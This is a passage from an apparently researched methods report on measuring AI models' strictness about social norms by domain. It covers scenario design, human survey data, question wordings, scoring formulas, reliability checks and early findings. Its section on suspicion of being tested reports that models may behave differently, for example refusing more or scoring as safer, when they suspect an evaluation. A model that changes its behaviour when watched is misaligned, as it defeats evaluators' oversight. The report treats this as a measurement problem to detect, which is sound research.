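If the test included only the bribe and the loud talker, the model would seem three times as harsh about civic honesty as about courtesy. The difference would disappear if the test compared the fare-dodger with the loud talker, or the official with the mourner.

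Matching scenarios on people's ratings is better than matching them on objective features such as how often someone does something. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judge harmful acts, such as violence, much more severely when they are frequent or large in scale, but that these factors make relatively little difference to judgments of impure acts, such as sacrilege. Adding "He has done it ten times" to a scenario would therefore worsen people's judgment of a violent act much more than their judgment of a sacrilegious one. Each domain should also include mild, moderate and grave violations, because a model may agree with people about mild violations and overreact to grave ones.

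The same act can be more serious in one society than in another. If the examiner uses American ratings to match the fare-dodger and the loud talker for seriousness, they may not match in a country where people find loud talk much worse than Americans do. A test of a model's estimates for a named society therefore needs ratings from that society.

Matching scenarios by seriousness suits questions about sanctions, where the examiner wants to know how harshly a model responds to equally serious acts. When the question is how wrong an act is, matching would remove the differences the examiner wants to measure, so the examiner instead compares the model's rating of each scenario with people's ratings of it.

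### Finding human ratings

GSEN has the broadest data on everyday behaviour. Participants answered in a local language, using one of 41 translated questionnaires. On average, a society's sample was 70 per cent students and had a mean age of 28. Eriksson and colleagues found that the average ratings of students alone correlated at .98 with those of the full samples. This is limited evidence that the ratings represent whole societies, because students made up most of the full samples and the correlation doesn't show how retired people would have answered.

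The amount of data also varies. The typical scenario has 54 ratings in each society, but a few have only one. The survey did not include kissing in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia, or flirting in Kuwait, so it lacks some of the data most relevant to checking a model's picture of sexual norms in the Gulf.

The WVS is stronger on sampling. According to EMERGE's catalogue entry, *World Values Survey Wave 6 2010-2012*, the survey uses nationally representative samples in almost 100 countries, and its questions on justifiability cover acts such as falsely claiming government benefits, prostitution and domestic violence. It is therefore useful for civic honesty and sexuality, where GSEN has little coverage. But its items don't specify a setting or cover how others should respond.

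There is less data on sanctions. For NormReact, 871 Americans recruited online each rated three scenarios, so only about six people rated each one. That is enough to compare a model with people across the whole set, but not to say the model got a particular scenario wrong. The 57-country study by Eriksson and colleagues has far more participants but only ten scenarios.

A profile that covers many domains will probably need to combine several of these sources, which use different scales. GSEN's scale runs from −2.5 to +2.5, and higher numbers mean more appropriate behaviour. On the five-point scale for moral foundations, however, higher numbers mean a more wrongful act. The examiner should give the model the same wording and scale that people saw, then convert the answers to a common scale.

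A faithful translation sometimes has to change the scenario. In the original version of one moral foundations scenario about loyalty, the American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* changes this to the Polish ambassador in Germany. A literal translation would have asked Polish people about disloyalty to another country.

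### Four ways to ask

Take a minor violation of civic honesty: "A man gets on a city bus by the back door and rides four stops without paying. Another passenger, a stranger to him, notices." An examiner could follow this with any of four questions:

1. "How appropriate is it for the man to ride without paying, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate)?"
2. "What should the other passenger do: nothing, tell a friend about it later, say something to the man, avoid him in future, or report him to the driver?"
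3. "Imagine you are the other passenger and have ten euros. For each euro you give up, the man loses three. How many euros do you give up?"
4. "What do you make of this?"

The rating measures how strong a norm the model assigns to the situation. It is the easiest form to compare with GSEN, and models nearly always answer it. In the comparison by Eriksson and colleagues, GPT-5 gave a written refusal to 195 of 82,935 requests, and three other models never did. Some of GPT-5's refusals contained a number, but the team left these out because the number was a general estimate, not one for the society in question.

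A justifiability rating, as in the WVS, differs a little from an appropriateness rating. Riding without paying is hardly appropriate, but someone might call it justifiable if the man had just lost his wallet. An examiner shouldn't mix the two wordings within a domain. Neither one measures what the model thinks should happen to the man.

NormReact offers eight reactions: doing nothing, gossip, verbal confrontation, physical confrontation, informing an authority, staying away, praise and celebration. Without the option of doing nothing, every model would look punitive. The positive options are useful because some people may admire an act that the examiner considers a violation.

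Asking for a single choice also hides how the model rates the other options. A model that picks "report him" might rate a quiet word as almost as good, or as unacceptable. In the 57-country study, participants rated each reaction separately, which takes longer but avoids this problem. In countries where people rated a sanction as more appropriate, they also reported using it more often, with correlations from .40 to .60.

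Some reactions are riskier than others for the person who uses them. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes gossip and exclusion as indirect punishments, which carry less risk of retaliation, whereas someone who confronts an offender risks being disliked or avoided. A chatbot faces none of these risks when it advises a passenger to speak up. If it recommends confrontation more often than people do, it may be harsher than they are, or it may fail to account for risks that they would consider.

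The costly choice is meant to deal with this by making sanctions expensive. It adapts third-party punishment, an experiment in which an uninvolved observer may pay to penalise someone who treated another person unfairly. The amount spent is easy to compare, but it doesn't show what kind of sanction the punisher would prefer. It is also doubtful that a model loses anything by spending imaginary euros. The choice might be more meaningful if the model had to give up something it needed for its task. For example, a model moderating a forum might have 20 actions for answering members' questions and lose one each time it penalises someone.

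Free text is closest to how people use chatbots. The model might condemn the man, sympathise with him, explain the local fines or ask why the user wants to know. The examiner must then score the reply, for instance on whether it expresses disapproval, how strongly, and whether it recommends a reaction. Another model can do the scoring, but the examiner should check a sample of its scores against human scores. Free text also shows whether the model volunteers a judgement, since a model that would rate the act −2 if asked might never criticise it unprompted.

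A profile needs at least the rating and the reactions, to cover both norms and sanctions. A sample of free-text replies can show how much of the model's strictness appears when users haven't asked for a verdict.

### Details of the wording

The examiner must choose between asking for a default judgment and asking for an estimate for a named society. "How appropriate is it in Japan?" is ambiguous, since the model might answer with its default judgment of what visitors to Japan should do. Asking the model to predict how people in Japan would rate the behaviour is clearer. Eriksson and colleagues used the prediction wording for their main results and tried the direct wording on a smaller set.

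The language of a prompt can hint at a culture even when the prompt names no country. To separate the effect of language from that of the named country, Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of those countries' four languages. If a model's answers about Turkey change when the question is in German, the language itself has an effect. They also compared Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation could not explain any difference the survey found between them.

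Asking how observers "would" react (descriptive) can get different answers from asking how they "should" react (injunctive). Rai and colleagues asked both, and found that people expected observers to gossip but did not think they should. A model that predicts gossip is therefore not necessarily recommending it. "Should" is better for measuring strictness, and "would" is better for testing whether a model can warn someone about the likely consequences of an act.

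The answer also depends on who is watching. NormReact divides observers into family and close friends, colleagues and acquaintances, and strangers. Its raters chose verbal or physical confrontation for 35 per cent of reactions by family and close friends and 8 per cent of reactions by strangers. For strangers, they chose doing nothing in 60 per cent of cases. If the bus scenario did not identify the other passenger as a stranger, one model might answer as if the passenger were a stranger and another as if she were the man's mother.

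The violator may also be the user, as in "I got on by the back door and rode four stops without paying." Any criticism in the reply is then a sanction of the user by the model. A model might criticize strangers more bluntly than users, or the reverse, so the examiner should ask both versions and report the results separately.

Testing every combination soon becomes unmanageable. With 60 scenarios, a default version and ten named societies, two verbs, three degrees of closeness and two kinds of violator, the question about reactions alone has 7,920 versions, before any repetition or translation. Fixing one main version and changing one feature at a time on a sample of scenarios is more practical. Eriksson and colleagues did this with 30 of their 150 scenarios, choosing two situations at random for each behaviour. Their two main findings held for all four models, both when they asked the direct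 question and when they used a scale from 0 to 100.

### Obeying norms and enforcing them

Many tests of social norms measure whether a model itself follows a norm, which is not the same as tightness. Someone may keep quiet in a library but never shush others, or shush others while being loud themselves.

*CultureForest* (2026) tests whether models follow local customs. Its 5,378 questions cover eight domains, including greetings, religion, family and business culture, across 53 countries and regions. Each question depends on three norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to societies' customs. The easy version is multiple choice, and only one option satisfies all three norms. In the medium version, the model judges each option separately as appropriate or not, and in the hard version, it writes its own answer.

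The leading models scored above 90 per cent on multiple choice but between 25 and 53 per cent on the medium version. Part of this fall comes from the marking, since a model gets credit on the medium version only if it judges all four options correctly. A model that was right about each option 85 per cent of the time would get all four right only about half the time, if its errors were independent. The fall therefore shows how far the form of a question can change a result, but it does not prove that the models know much less than their multiple-choice scores suggest.

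For the hard version, a small model trained for the purpose classified each answer as satisfying a norm, violating it or being neutral. A neutral answer lost half as many points as a violation. On a scale from −100 to 100, the leading models scored between 33 and 60. They rarely violated a norm but often gave neutral answers, especially when the norm was strict. GPT-5.2's answers were neutral 29 per cent of the time for norms that people may sometimes break and 33 per cent of the time for norms they may never break.

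*CultureForest* grades how strict each norm is, not how strictly a model applies it. A model that advises a visitor to take off their shoes at the door satisfies the norm, but its advice doesn't show whether it would treat forgetting as excusable. A low score doesn't imply leniency either, because a model can lose points for being vague.

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes norms between people from norms between a person and an AI. A model breaks the first kind if it misleads users about a norm and encourages them to violate it. It breaks the second kind through its own manner towards the user, for example by being impolite. The team generated 40 prompts for each norm by combining four kinds of request, five ways the request could relate to the norm, and versions with and without the country's name. In some prompts, the user challenges or openly breaks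 the norm.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on three older models. When no country was named, the violation rate for norms between people was 22 per cent for Google's Gemini 2 Flash, 15 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Naming the country lowered Gemini's rate to 16 per cent, did not change GPT-4o's and raised Claude's to 7 per cent. The figures are tentative because language models decided which norms were relevant and whether a reply violated them, and the team had not yet checked those decisions against human experts' judgments.

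Enforcing one norm can even mean violating another. *Cultural Compass* includes a Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited, which Cheng and colleagues apply to AI as well as to people. If a Canadian user asked for help with a hotel booking and the model criticised them for having an affair, it would break this norm by sanctioning the user. That response would count as a failure on a test of obedience but as strictness on a test of tightness.

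*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) puts the tested model in a group chat where it can be sanctioned. The other members, all played by another language model, follow a rule that nobody mentions. For example, after an exam the group may expect dark jokes about bad grades, so a sympathetic message would be out of place. When the model breaks the rule, the others show their disapproval by telling it off directly or mocking it. Six models each took part in 1,000 of these chats, which lasted up to eight turns. The whole test cost about $966 in fees.

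Jacniacki and Bilski measured how often a model backed down within three turns of being sanctioned, by apologising, taking back what it had said or changing its tone. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80 per cent, while the other four ranged from 72 per cent for Google's smaller Gemma 3 to 58 per cent for Mistral Medium 3.1. Across all models, the rate was 80 per cent after a direct reprimand but 61 per cent after mockery, so the models may have missed some of the irony.

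The study also tested whether models learned from watching the group. For Claude and Gemini, the more examples of the rule a model had seen before its first mistake, the fewer mistakes it made later (correlations of −.33 and −.24). The other models showed no such relationship. Easier chats could explain part of the correlations, since a model would make its first mistake later in them and fewer mistakes overall. They probably don't explain all of it, because they should have produced the same pattern in all six models.

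Jacniacki and Bilski paired some rules with their opposites to distinguish learning from habit. Models complied 99 per cent of the time when the group used first names or other informal address, but only 64 per cent when it expected formality. If the test had included only informal groups, the models would have seemed almost perfectly adaptable. A test of strictness should likewise include some scenarios in which the group punishes a behaviour and others in which the group welcomes it.

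One weakness of *SCENE* is that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chats, played the other members and scored the results, which might favour Gemini 3.1 Pro. Also, in the chats where the model broke the rule, the scorer identified the intended type of sanction only 72 per cent of the time. *LoSoNA* (2026), a similar test, is smaller but more carefully checked. People reviewed all 38 of its scenarios, 22 of which take place at work. An employer might therefore prefer it, but it has too few scenarios, spread over too many norms, to give separate domain scores.

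An examiner could also use the group chat to measure sanctioning, by having another member break the group's rule and recording whether the model rebuked them, made a joke of it, complained to someone else or stayed silent. Silence would be ambiguous, because a tolerant model and one that hadn't detected the rule would behave alike. Running each chat a second time with the rule stated at the start would help distinguish the two.

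## Calculating a profile and checking that it is reliable

Once a model has answered the scenarios, the examiner turns its answers into a few scores. The arithmetic is short, but checking the scores takes more work, because a model can give very consistent answers that depend more on a question's layout than on its content.

### From answers to domain scores

The basic score is the strictness offset, which is the model's average sanction minus the human average on the same scenarios. The examiner calculates one for each domain:

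offset = [(s₁ − h₁) + (s₂ − h₂) + … + (sₙ − hₙ)] ÷ n

Here n is the number of scenarios in the domain, each s is the model's average sanction for a scenario, and each h is the human average for the same one. For example, if people recommend a sanction of 3 out of 10 for fare-dodging and 9 for bribery, while the model recommends 5 and 9, the differences are 2 and 0. The offset for civic honesty is therefore +1, which means the model is stricter than people in this domain.

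On an acceptability scale, high numbers mean leniency, so the examiner subtracts the model's rating from the human rating instead. The examiner can divide each offset by the length of its scale to put different scales into the same units. Half a point on GSEN's scale, which is five points long, is a tenth of the range, as is one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings and penalties still need separate profiles because they are different things.

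An offset of zero can hide a disagreement about proportion. Suppose people recommend a penalty of 3 for talking loudly on a bus and 9 for insulting a widow at a funeral, while a model recommends 5 and 7. Both average 6, but the model is too hard on the talker and too soft on the mourner. The slope of sanction on severity detects this. It is the number of points of sanction that the model adds for each extra point of severity:

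slope = Σ(v − v̄)(s − s̄) ÷ Σ(v − v̄)²

Here v is the severity of a scenario, a bar marks an average, and Σ is the sum over all scenarios. If people rate the severity of the two acts as 3 and 9, their slope is 1 and the model's is 0.33.

The examiner should calculate the slope once with people's severity ratings and once with the model's own. If a model's penalties rise steeply only with people's ratings, the model is harsh because it judges grave acts to be more severe than people do. Imprecise severity ratings flatten the slope, so a set such as NormReact, with about six raters per scenario, would make a model seem less sensitive to severity than it is.

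### Separating level from profile

The spread across domains shows how uneven a model's strictness is. It is the standard deviation of the model's offsets:

spread = √{[(o₁ − ō)² + (o₂ − ō)² + … + (o_D − ō)²] ÷ D}

Each o is the offset for one domain, ō is their average, and D is the number of domains. The following example uses invented offsets for two models.

| Domain | Model A | Model B | Average of A and B |
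|---|---|---|---|
| Work | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.25 |
| Public courtesy | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.55 |
| Sexuality | −0.9 | +0.3 | −0.30 |
| Civic honesty | +1.1 | +0.3 | +0.70 |
| Average | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.30 |

Both models average +0.3, so a single score would make each look slightly stricter than people. Model B is slightly stricter in every domain. Model A is slightly stricter only in the work domain, much stricter about civic honesty, and much more lenient about sex. The spread is 0.76 for model A and 0 for model B.

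To compare several models, the examiner can split each offset into four parts:

offset = overall average + model part + domain part + model-by-domain part

The model part is the model's average minus the overall average, and the domain part is the domain's average minus the overall average. The model-by-domain part is whatever remains. For model A on sexuality, the four parts are 0.3, 0, −0.6 and −0.6, which add up to −0.9.

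Squaring the parts and adding them up over all eight offsets shows how much of the variation comes from each source.

| Source | Calculation | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 × (0² + 0²) | 0 |
| Domain | 2 × [(−0.05)² + 0.25² + (−0.6)² + 0.4²] | 1.17 |
| Model-by-domain | 2 × [(−0.05)² + 0.25² + (−0.6)² + 0.4²] | 1.17 |

The 0 for model means that the two models are equally strict overall. The 1.17 for domain means that, on average, the pair departs from people more in some domains than in others. Here all of that variation comes from model A, so the figure doesn't mean that both models vary by domain. The 1.17 for model-by-domain means that the models have different profiles, which the single average doesn't show.

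If model B instead had the same offsets as model A, the sum for domain would be 4.68 and the sum for model-by-domain would be 0, so one profile would describe both models. If model B were the mirror image of model A (+0.4, −0.2, +1.5 and −0.5), the sum for domain would be 0 and the sum for model-by-domain would be 4.68. Both models would average +0.3 in either case.

Some of the model-by-domain variation is always due to chance. If each offset has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.3, chance adds an average of 3 × 0.3², or 0.27, to this variation, where 3 is (number of models − 1) × (number of domains − 1). With a standard error of 0.6, chance would add 1.08, so the 1.17 in the example would be weak evidence that the profiles differ.

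A more precise method uses every individual answer. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate over 100,000 words for qualities such as pleasantness and morality, five times each. They split each rating as follows:

rating = overall average + word + model + model-by-word + remaining noise

Model-by-word variance averaged 16.9 per cent of the total, meaning that models disagreed about particular words and not just in their general level. The share ranged from 4.8 to 34 per cent, depending on the quality being measured. For morality, the models also differed substantially in overall level. The method also applies to scenarios, but the percentages may not, because they come from single words.

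For a strictness test, the examiner would replace words with scenarios and add terms for domain and model-by-domain. The examiner can then compare the model-by-domain term with the model-by-scenario term. If the gap in strictness between two models changes as much from kissing to flirting as it does from sex to tax, the apparent difference between domains may only reflect which scenarios the examiner chose.

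A similar calculation applies to named-society estimates. Compression is the spread of a model's estimates across societies divided by the spread of the human averages:

compression = standard deviation of estimates ÷ standard deviation of human averages

If people in three societies rate an act 2, 4 and 6, and the model predicts 3, 4 and 5, compression is 0.5, so the model understates the differences between the societies. Small human samples exaggerate those differences, which lowers the compression figure even for an accurate model.

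### Repeats, wordings and scales

A model can answer the same question differently each time because it chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The examiner should ask each question several times and average the answers. If answers to the same question vary a lot, small differences between domains may be noise.

Each question needs a fresh conversation. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers gave chatbot characters a whole set of scenarios in one conversation. One character remarked that it was in a "lightning round", and the signs that it suspected a test grew stronger as the conversation went on. In a strictness test, a similar problem might make scores rise or fall with a scenario's place in the list.

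*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how further training changed two small models. Kaplan first ran a null test, comparing two independent batches of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any difference in the results is noise. An examiner can run the same test on strictness offsets, and should not read much into a gap between two models that is no larger than the gap between two batches from the same model.

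Kaplan's work also gives a reason to report domains separately. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, two shifted clearly but the overall score did not change.

Agreement between repeated runs is not enough to show that a profile is reliable. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this with simulated ratings of how appropriately language learners wrote a request to a professor. When the same model answered the same prompt repeatedly, its ratings had a typical reliability of .93, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single rating fell to .74 when Kishore also counted differences between prompts and between models as error.

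Kishore recommends averaging over several models because the aim is to grade learners. An examiner who is comparing models can't do that, but can average over wordings. For five answers from a single model, Kishore's formulas and simulated figures imply a reliability of .90 if all five are to the same wording, and .96 if each is to a different wording. Lowering the temperature would make repeated answers to one wording agree more closely, but would not reduce the differences between wordings.

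Low variation between repeats is also not tightness in Uz's sense, because the repeats come from one system and not from people who could have disagreed. Lowering the temperature can make the repeats more alike. The examiner should report variation between repeats as a measure of precision, separately from strictness.

The order of the answer options can matter more than the wording. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models. They reversed the order of the options and changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of its answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data. An examiner should therefore use both orders. If reversing the order changes the sign of a domain's offset, the test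 hasn't established whether the model is strict or lenient in that domain.

The number of response options also affects the results. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries. It chose the neutral option every time on a five-point scale, but seemed to value some countries' people more than others on a four-point scale with no neutral option.

GSEN's six-point scale has no neutral option either. A model that neither approves nor disapproves of a behaviour has to answer −0.5 or +0.5, which could create a small offset. The examiner needs this scale to compare the model with people, but can repeat some scenarios with a neutral option. If the model often chooses it, small offsets on the original scale mean little.

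Some models can reason before they answer, and turning reasoning on or off can also change the result. Kaplan trained one such model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An examiner should test a model with the setting its users will have, or report a profile for each setting.

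### Split halves and resampling

Split-half reliability shows whether a domain score depends on which behaviours the examiner happened to include. The examiner divides the behaviours in a domain at random into two halves, calculates every model's offset from each half, and correlates the two sets of offsets across models. Because each half is shorter than the full test, the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the result:

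reliability of the full test = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at .60, the full test has an estimated reliability of .75. The examiner should repeat this with many random splits, since a single split may produce a high correlation by chance.

Split-half reliability can be high in every domain even when the models have the same profile, because a model that is strict about everything will be strict in both halves of every domain. To check the profiles, the examiner should correlate the model-by-domain parts from the two halves. In the invented example, model A's −0.6 for sexuality should appear in both halves.

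The examiner can find an offset's margin of error by resampling. A computer draws behaviours at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the test contains, and then recalculates the offset. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives the margin of error.

It is important to draw whole behaviours, with all their scenarios, and not single scenarios. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions and resampled whole questions, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be similar. Likewise, a model that disapproves of kissing on a bus will probably disapprove of it in a library, so ten scenarios about kissing contain less information than ten about different behaviours. The following formula gives a rough idea of how much less:

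effective number of scenarios = n ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of scenarios, k is the number per behaviour, and ρ is the correlation between scenarios that share a behaviour. With four behaviours in ten situations each and a correlation of .5, 40 scenarios give about as much information as seven independent ones. Resampling single scenarios would make the margin of error less than half as wide as it should be. A domain containing only kissing and flirting is too small for either method, because resampling can produce only three combinations: both, kissing twice or flirting twice.

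Examiners who drop scenarios or redraw domains after seeing the answers need new data to test the revised version. Leng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the Chinese Cultural Tightness–Looseness Scale and General Tightness–Looseness Scale*, randomly divided 4,773 people in China into two groups. They used one group's answers to revise two tightness questionnaires and the other's to check the revisions. For the questionnaire about people's own lives, two scores, one for compliance with norms and one for social sanctions, fitted the answers much better than a single score. Examiners of models should likewise test whether ratings and sanctions measure the same thing before combining them.

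### Correcting for response style

Gelfand and colleagues (2011) corrected for some people's habit of agreeing with everything. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) made the same kind of correction in a survey of 43 countries. It used within-person standardisation, which estimates how a person uses the scale from their other answers.

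Andrighetto and colleagues corrected each person's answers to the six tightness statements by subtracting that person's average rating of how appropriate 50 things were. Suppose two people both average 4.5 on the statements, but one averages 2.5 on the appropriateness ratings and the other 3.5. Their corrected tightness scores are 2.0 and 1.0. Corrected and uncorrected scores correlated at about .84, so the correction changes the results somewhat, but not drastically.

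One weakness of the method is that a low average may reflect a person's opinions rather than how they use the scale. Someone who really finds most behaviour inappropriate will have a low average, and so get a higher tightness score. For a model, the appropriateness ratings are the measure of strictness, so subtracting the model's own average would set its overall level to zero and leave only the shape of its profile.

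Models' scores need some correction for a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the statement says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that included statements with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". This tendency accounted for between 81 and 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with between 9 and 16 per cent among people. It was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear.

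A model's preference for high numbers can make a bad test look reliable. On questionnaires whose items nearly all pointed in the same direction, the models' answers had an internal consistency of .85 to .96. On balanced questionnaires, it fell to around zero. A test made up only of questions like "How unacceptable is this?" might therefore measure the preference for high numbers.

A better correction for models is to ask about each scenario in both directions. Adapted to strictness, the formulas used by Meyer and colleagues are:

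strictness = m + (U − W) ÷ 2

response bias = (U + W) ÷ 2 − m

Here U is the answer to "How unacceptable is this?", W is the answer to "How acceptable is this?", and m is the midpoint of the scale. Suppose a model gives U = 5 and W = 4 on a scale from 1 to 6 (m = 3.5). Its strictness is 4, which is only mildly strict, and its response bias is +1, which means it tends to give high numbers. If the models that give high answers to one version of the question also tend to give high answers to the other, the differences between models are mostly bias.

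The two questions must be true opposites. Leng and colleagues dropped the one reverse-scored tightness statement, about freedom, because it correlated negatively (−.31) with the total score, perhaps because people think a country can have both clear norms and plenty of freedom. Any bias in the human ratings also remains after the correction, since surveys such as GSEN asked participants each question in only one direction.

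An examiner could instead estimate a model's bias from questions unrelated to norms, such as how heavy various objects are. But Kriegmair and Wulff found that the differences in models' overall rating levels depended on what they were rating, so a correction based on ratings of weight might not work for ratings of bribery.

Meyer and colleagues found a similar bias when models had to choose between options, with some models favouring a particular label or position. When asking a model how to respond to a violation, the examiner should therefore shuffle the possible reactions. If the model chooses "report him" much more often when it comes first, its choice depends partly on the order of the options.

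### Whether scores predict behaviour

A reliable score may still be a poor predictor of what a model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* with 17 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They used three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and the five classic moral foundations.

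The researchers first measured reliability as the proportion of answers that stayed the same after a change to the question. When they reworded the questions, most models were about as consistent as a sample of 144 Americans. When they reversed the answer options, consistency was often poor. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on sexism, although the larger Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91 per cent. Changing a colon to a question mark had less effect, with most models keeping at least three quarters of their answers.

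Part of this inconsistency may be random. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 67 per cent of its answers about morality after the change in punctuation and 62 per cent after the reversal, which suggests that many of its answers might have changed even if the question had stayed the same. An examiner therefore needs to repeat an identical prompt for comparison.

The models' questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as people's do. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of .47). These correlations alone are not enough to show that the questionnaires worked.

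Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with behaviour in three tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. One model could not follow the instructions, which left 16. The scores did not predict behaviour in any task. Correlations between scores and behaviour were weak or negative for the moral foundations and negative for sexism and racism, so models with low sexism or racism scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words about warmth and kindness.

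The evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. On fairness, the models' advice scores ranged only from .59 to .71, and some models varied by nearly as much between runs, so their order would have been hard to predict even with a good questionnaire. On racism, the models differed far more from one another than between runs, so noise can't explain the failure to predict their order. But larger models tended to show more bias in their recommendations, perhaps because they had more information about Chicago's neighbourhoods, which a model needs to steer people there by race, whatever its attitudes.

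Questions about a specific behaviour may predict a model's behaviour better than general personality questions do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared general personality questions with questions about the task, such as how carefully the model intended to play a card game. Within a single conversation, answers to the task questions correlated at about .40 with behaviour on tasks involving risk, honesty and giving in to others' opinions. General personality scores predicted almost nothing.

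However, this partly depended on the model being able to see its earlier answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues asked the questions in one conversation and tested the behaviour in another, only 2 of the 11 models still showed a clear positive relationship overall. On the honesty task, the correlation fell only from .67 to .53, but on the task that tested giving in to others' opinions, it fell from .47 to about zero.

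An examiner could validate a tightness profile by having each model rate insults in one conversation and moderate a forum containing similar insults in another. If the models that rate insults most harshly don't also remove the most posts, the ratings don't predict moderation. The examiner should repeat the check in each domain, since the results for honesty and conformity show that a score may predict one kind of behaviour but not another.

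### Suspicion of being tested

Models sometimes recognise a test and may then answer differently. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the models mentioned being tested more often and showed much less bias. An examiner can add a similar note to some of the scenarios. If the offsets change, the model's strictness depends on whether it thinks it is being tested.

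Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour in one study, but made a model refuse more requests in another. Kaplan got much the same results from the questions that looked most like tests as from the others.

None of these studies measured strictness, so a model that suspects a test might become harsher or more lenient. A model may also be affected without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes a study in which models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. An examiner should therefore compare scenarios that look like test questions with ones written like ordinary user messages, whether or not the model remarks on the difference.

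## How strictly models judge violations in different domains

No study published by early December 2026 appears to score AI models on tightness by domain. Eriksson and colleagues study a related subject, but they use tightness to describe the societies whose norms the models predict, not the models themselves. The evidence comes from studies with other aims, in which researchers asked models how justifiable, wrong or appropriate various acts and feelings are. Most of the models in these studies are no longer current.

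### Civic honesty and private life

The sharpest contrast between domains comes from a study of a single model. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) put 13 questions from the WVS and EVS to gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Each question asks how justifiable something is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The team used the surveys' own wording in every language in which interviewers had asked the questions, named no country in the prompts, and averaged ten answers for each question and language. A country's score is the average across its languages, weighted by the share of its questionnaires in each, so the Canadian score is 77 per cent English and 23 per cent French.

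Four of the questions concern civic honesty: claiming government benefits without being entitled to them, avoiding a fare, cheating on taxes and accepting a bribe. The model's answers were close to 1 for almost every country, while people in most countries gave less severe answers, so the model's strictness offset in this domain was positive.

Some of that offset may come from comparing the model with an average. Suppose that, when asked about cheating on taxes, seven in ten people answer 1 (never justifiable) and the other three answer 6. The average is 2.5, so a model that always answers 1 appears 1.5 points stricter than people, even though most people also answered 1. Vicario and colleagues compared averages, so their results don't show whether the model is stricter than a typical person or its answers only vary less than people's.

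On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers stayed near the range typical of Western countries, whatever the language. It agreed fairly well with people in those countries and less well with people elsewhere.

The paper contradicts itself about the direction of that disagreement. Its results section calls the model "more restrictive" than people outside the West, but its discussion describes Western countries as more accepting. If people in one country averaged 2 for divorce and Western averages lay between 6 and 8, a model answering within the Western range would be more accepting than that country. The signs of the reported gaps don't resolve this. The appendix defines a gap as the survey average minus the model's, so a negative gap should mean the model is more permissive, yet the results section also reports negative gaps for civic dishonesty, where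 the model was clearly stricter. "More restrictive" is probably a mistake, and the model was more lenient about private life than people outside the West. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found something similar in still older models, such as GPT-2 Large, which tended to rate the WVS's moral topics as more acceptable than people did.

The third group of questions covers suicide, prostitution and the death penalty. The model was more accepting of these than people outside the West were, but the difference had no consistent direction in Western countries. This result is weaker because, according to the paper's discussion section, the model's answers and people's largely overlapped. The three acts also have little in common. Someone might accept prostitution and reject the death penalty, so an average over the group is hard to interpret as strictness.

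The last domain is a single question about political violence. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers varied widely between countries, and many were near the middle of the scale. The model was more lenient than people on this question, though it was stricter about bus fares. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how the model interprets the phrase, which it might take to mean a riot in one language and an assassination in another.

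The model has one score per language, so Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia all share the same score. This makes countries look more alike in the model's answers than in the surveys, even if the model has information about how they differ. Sharing scores can't explain the wider spread for political violence, though.

The team also grouped the questions by how the gap between model and survey varied from country to country, so the grouping itself partly creates the differences between domains in that variation. It does not create the differences in average strictness, because the team first removed each question's average gap. The first two groups resemble the division between dishonest acts and personal or sexual matters that earlier researchers found in people's WVS answers.

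### Harm, fairness and loyalty

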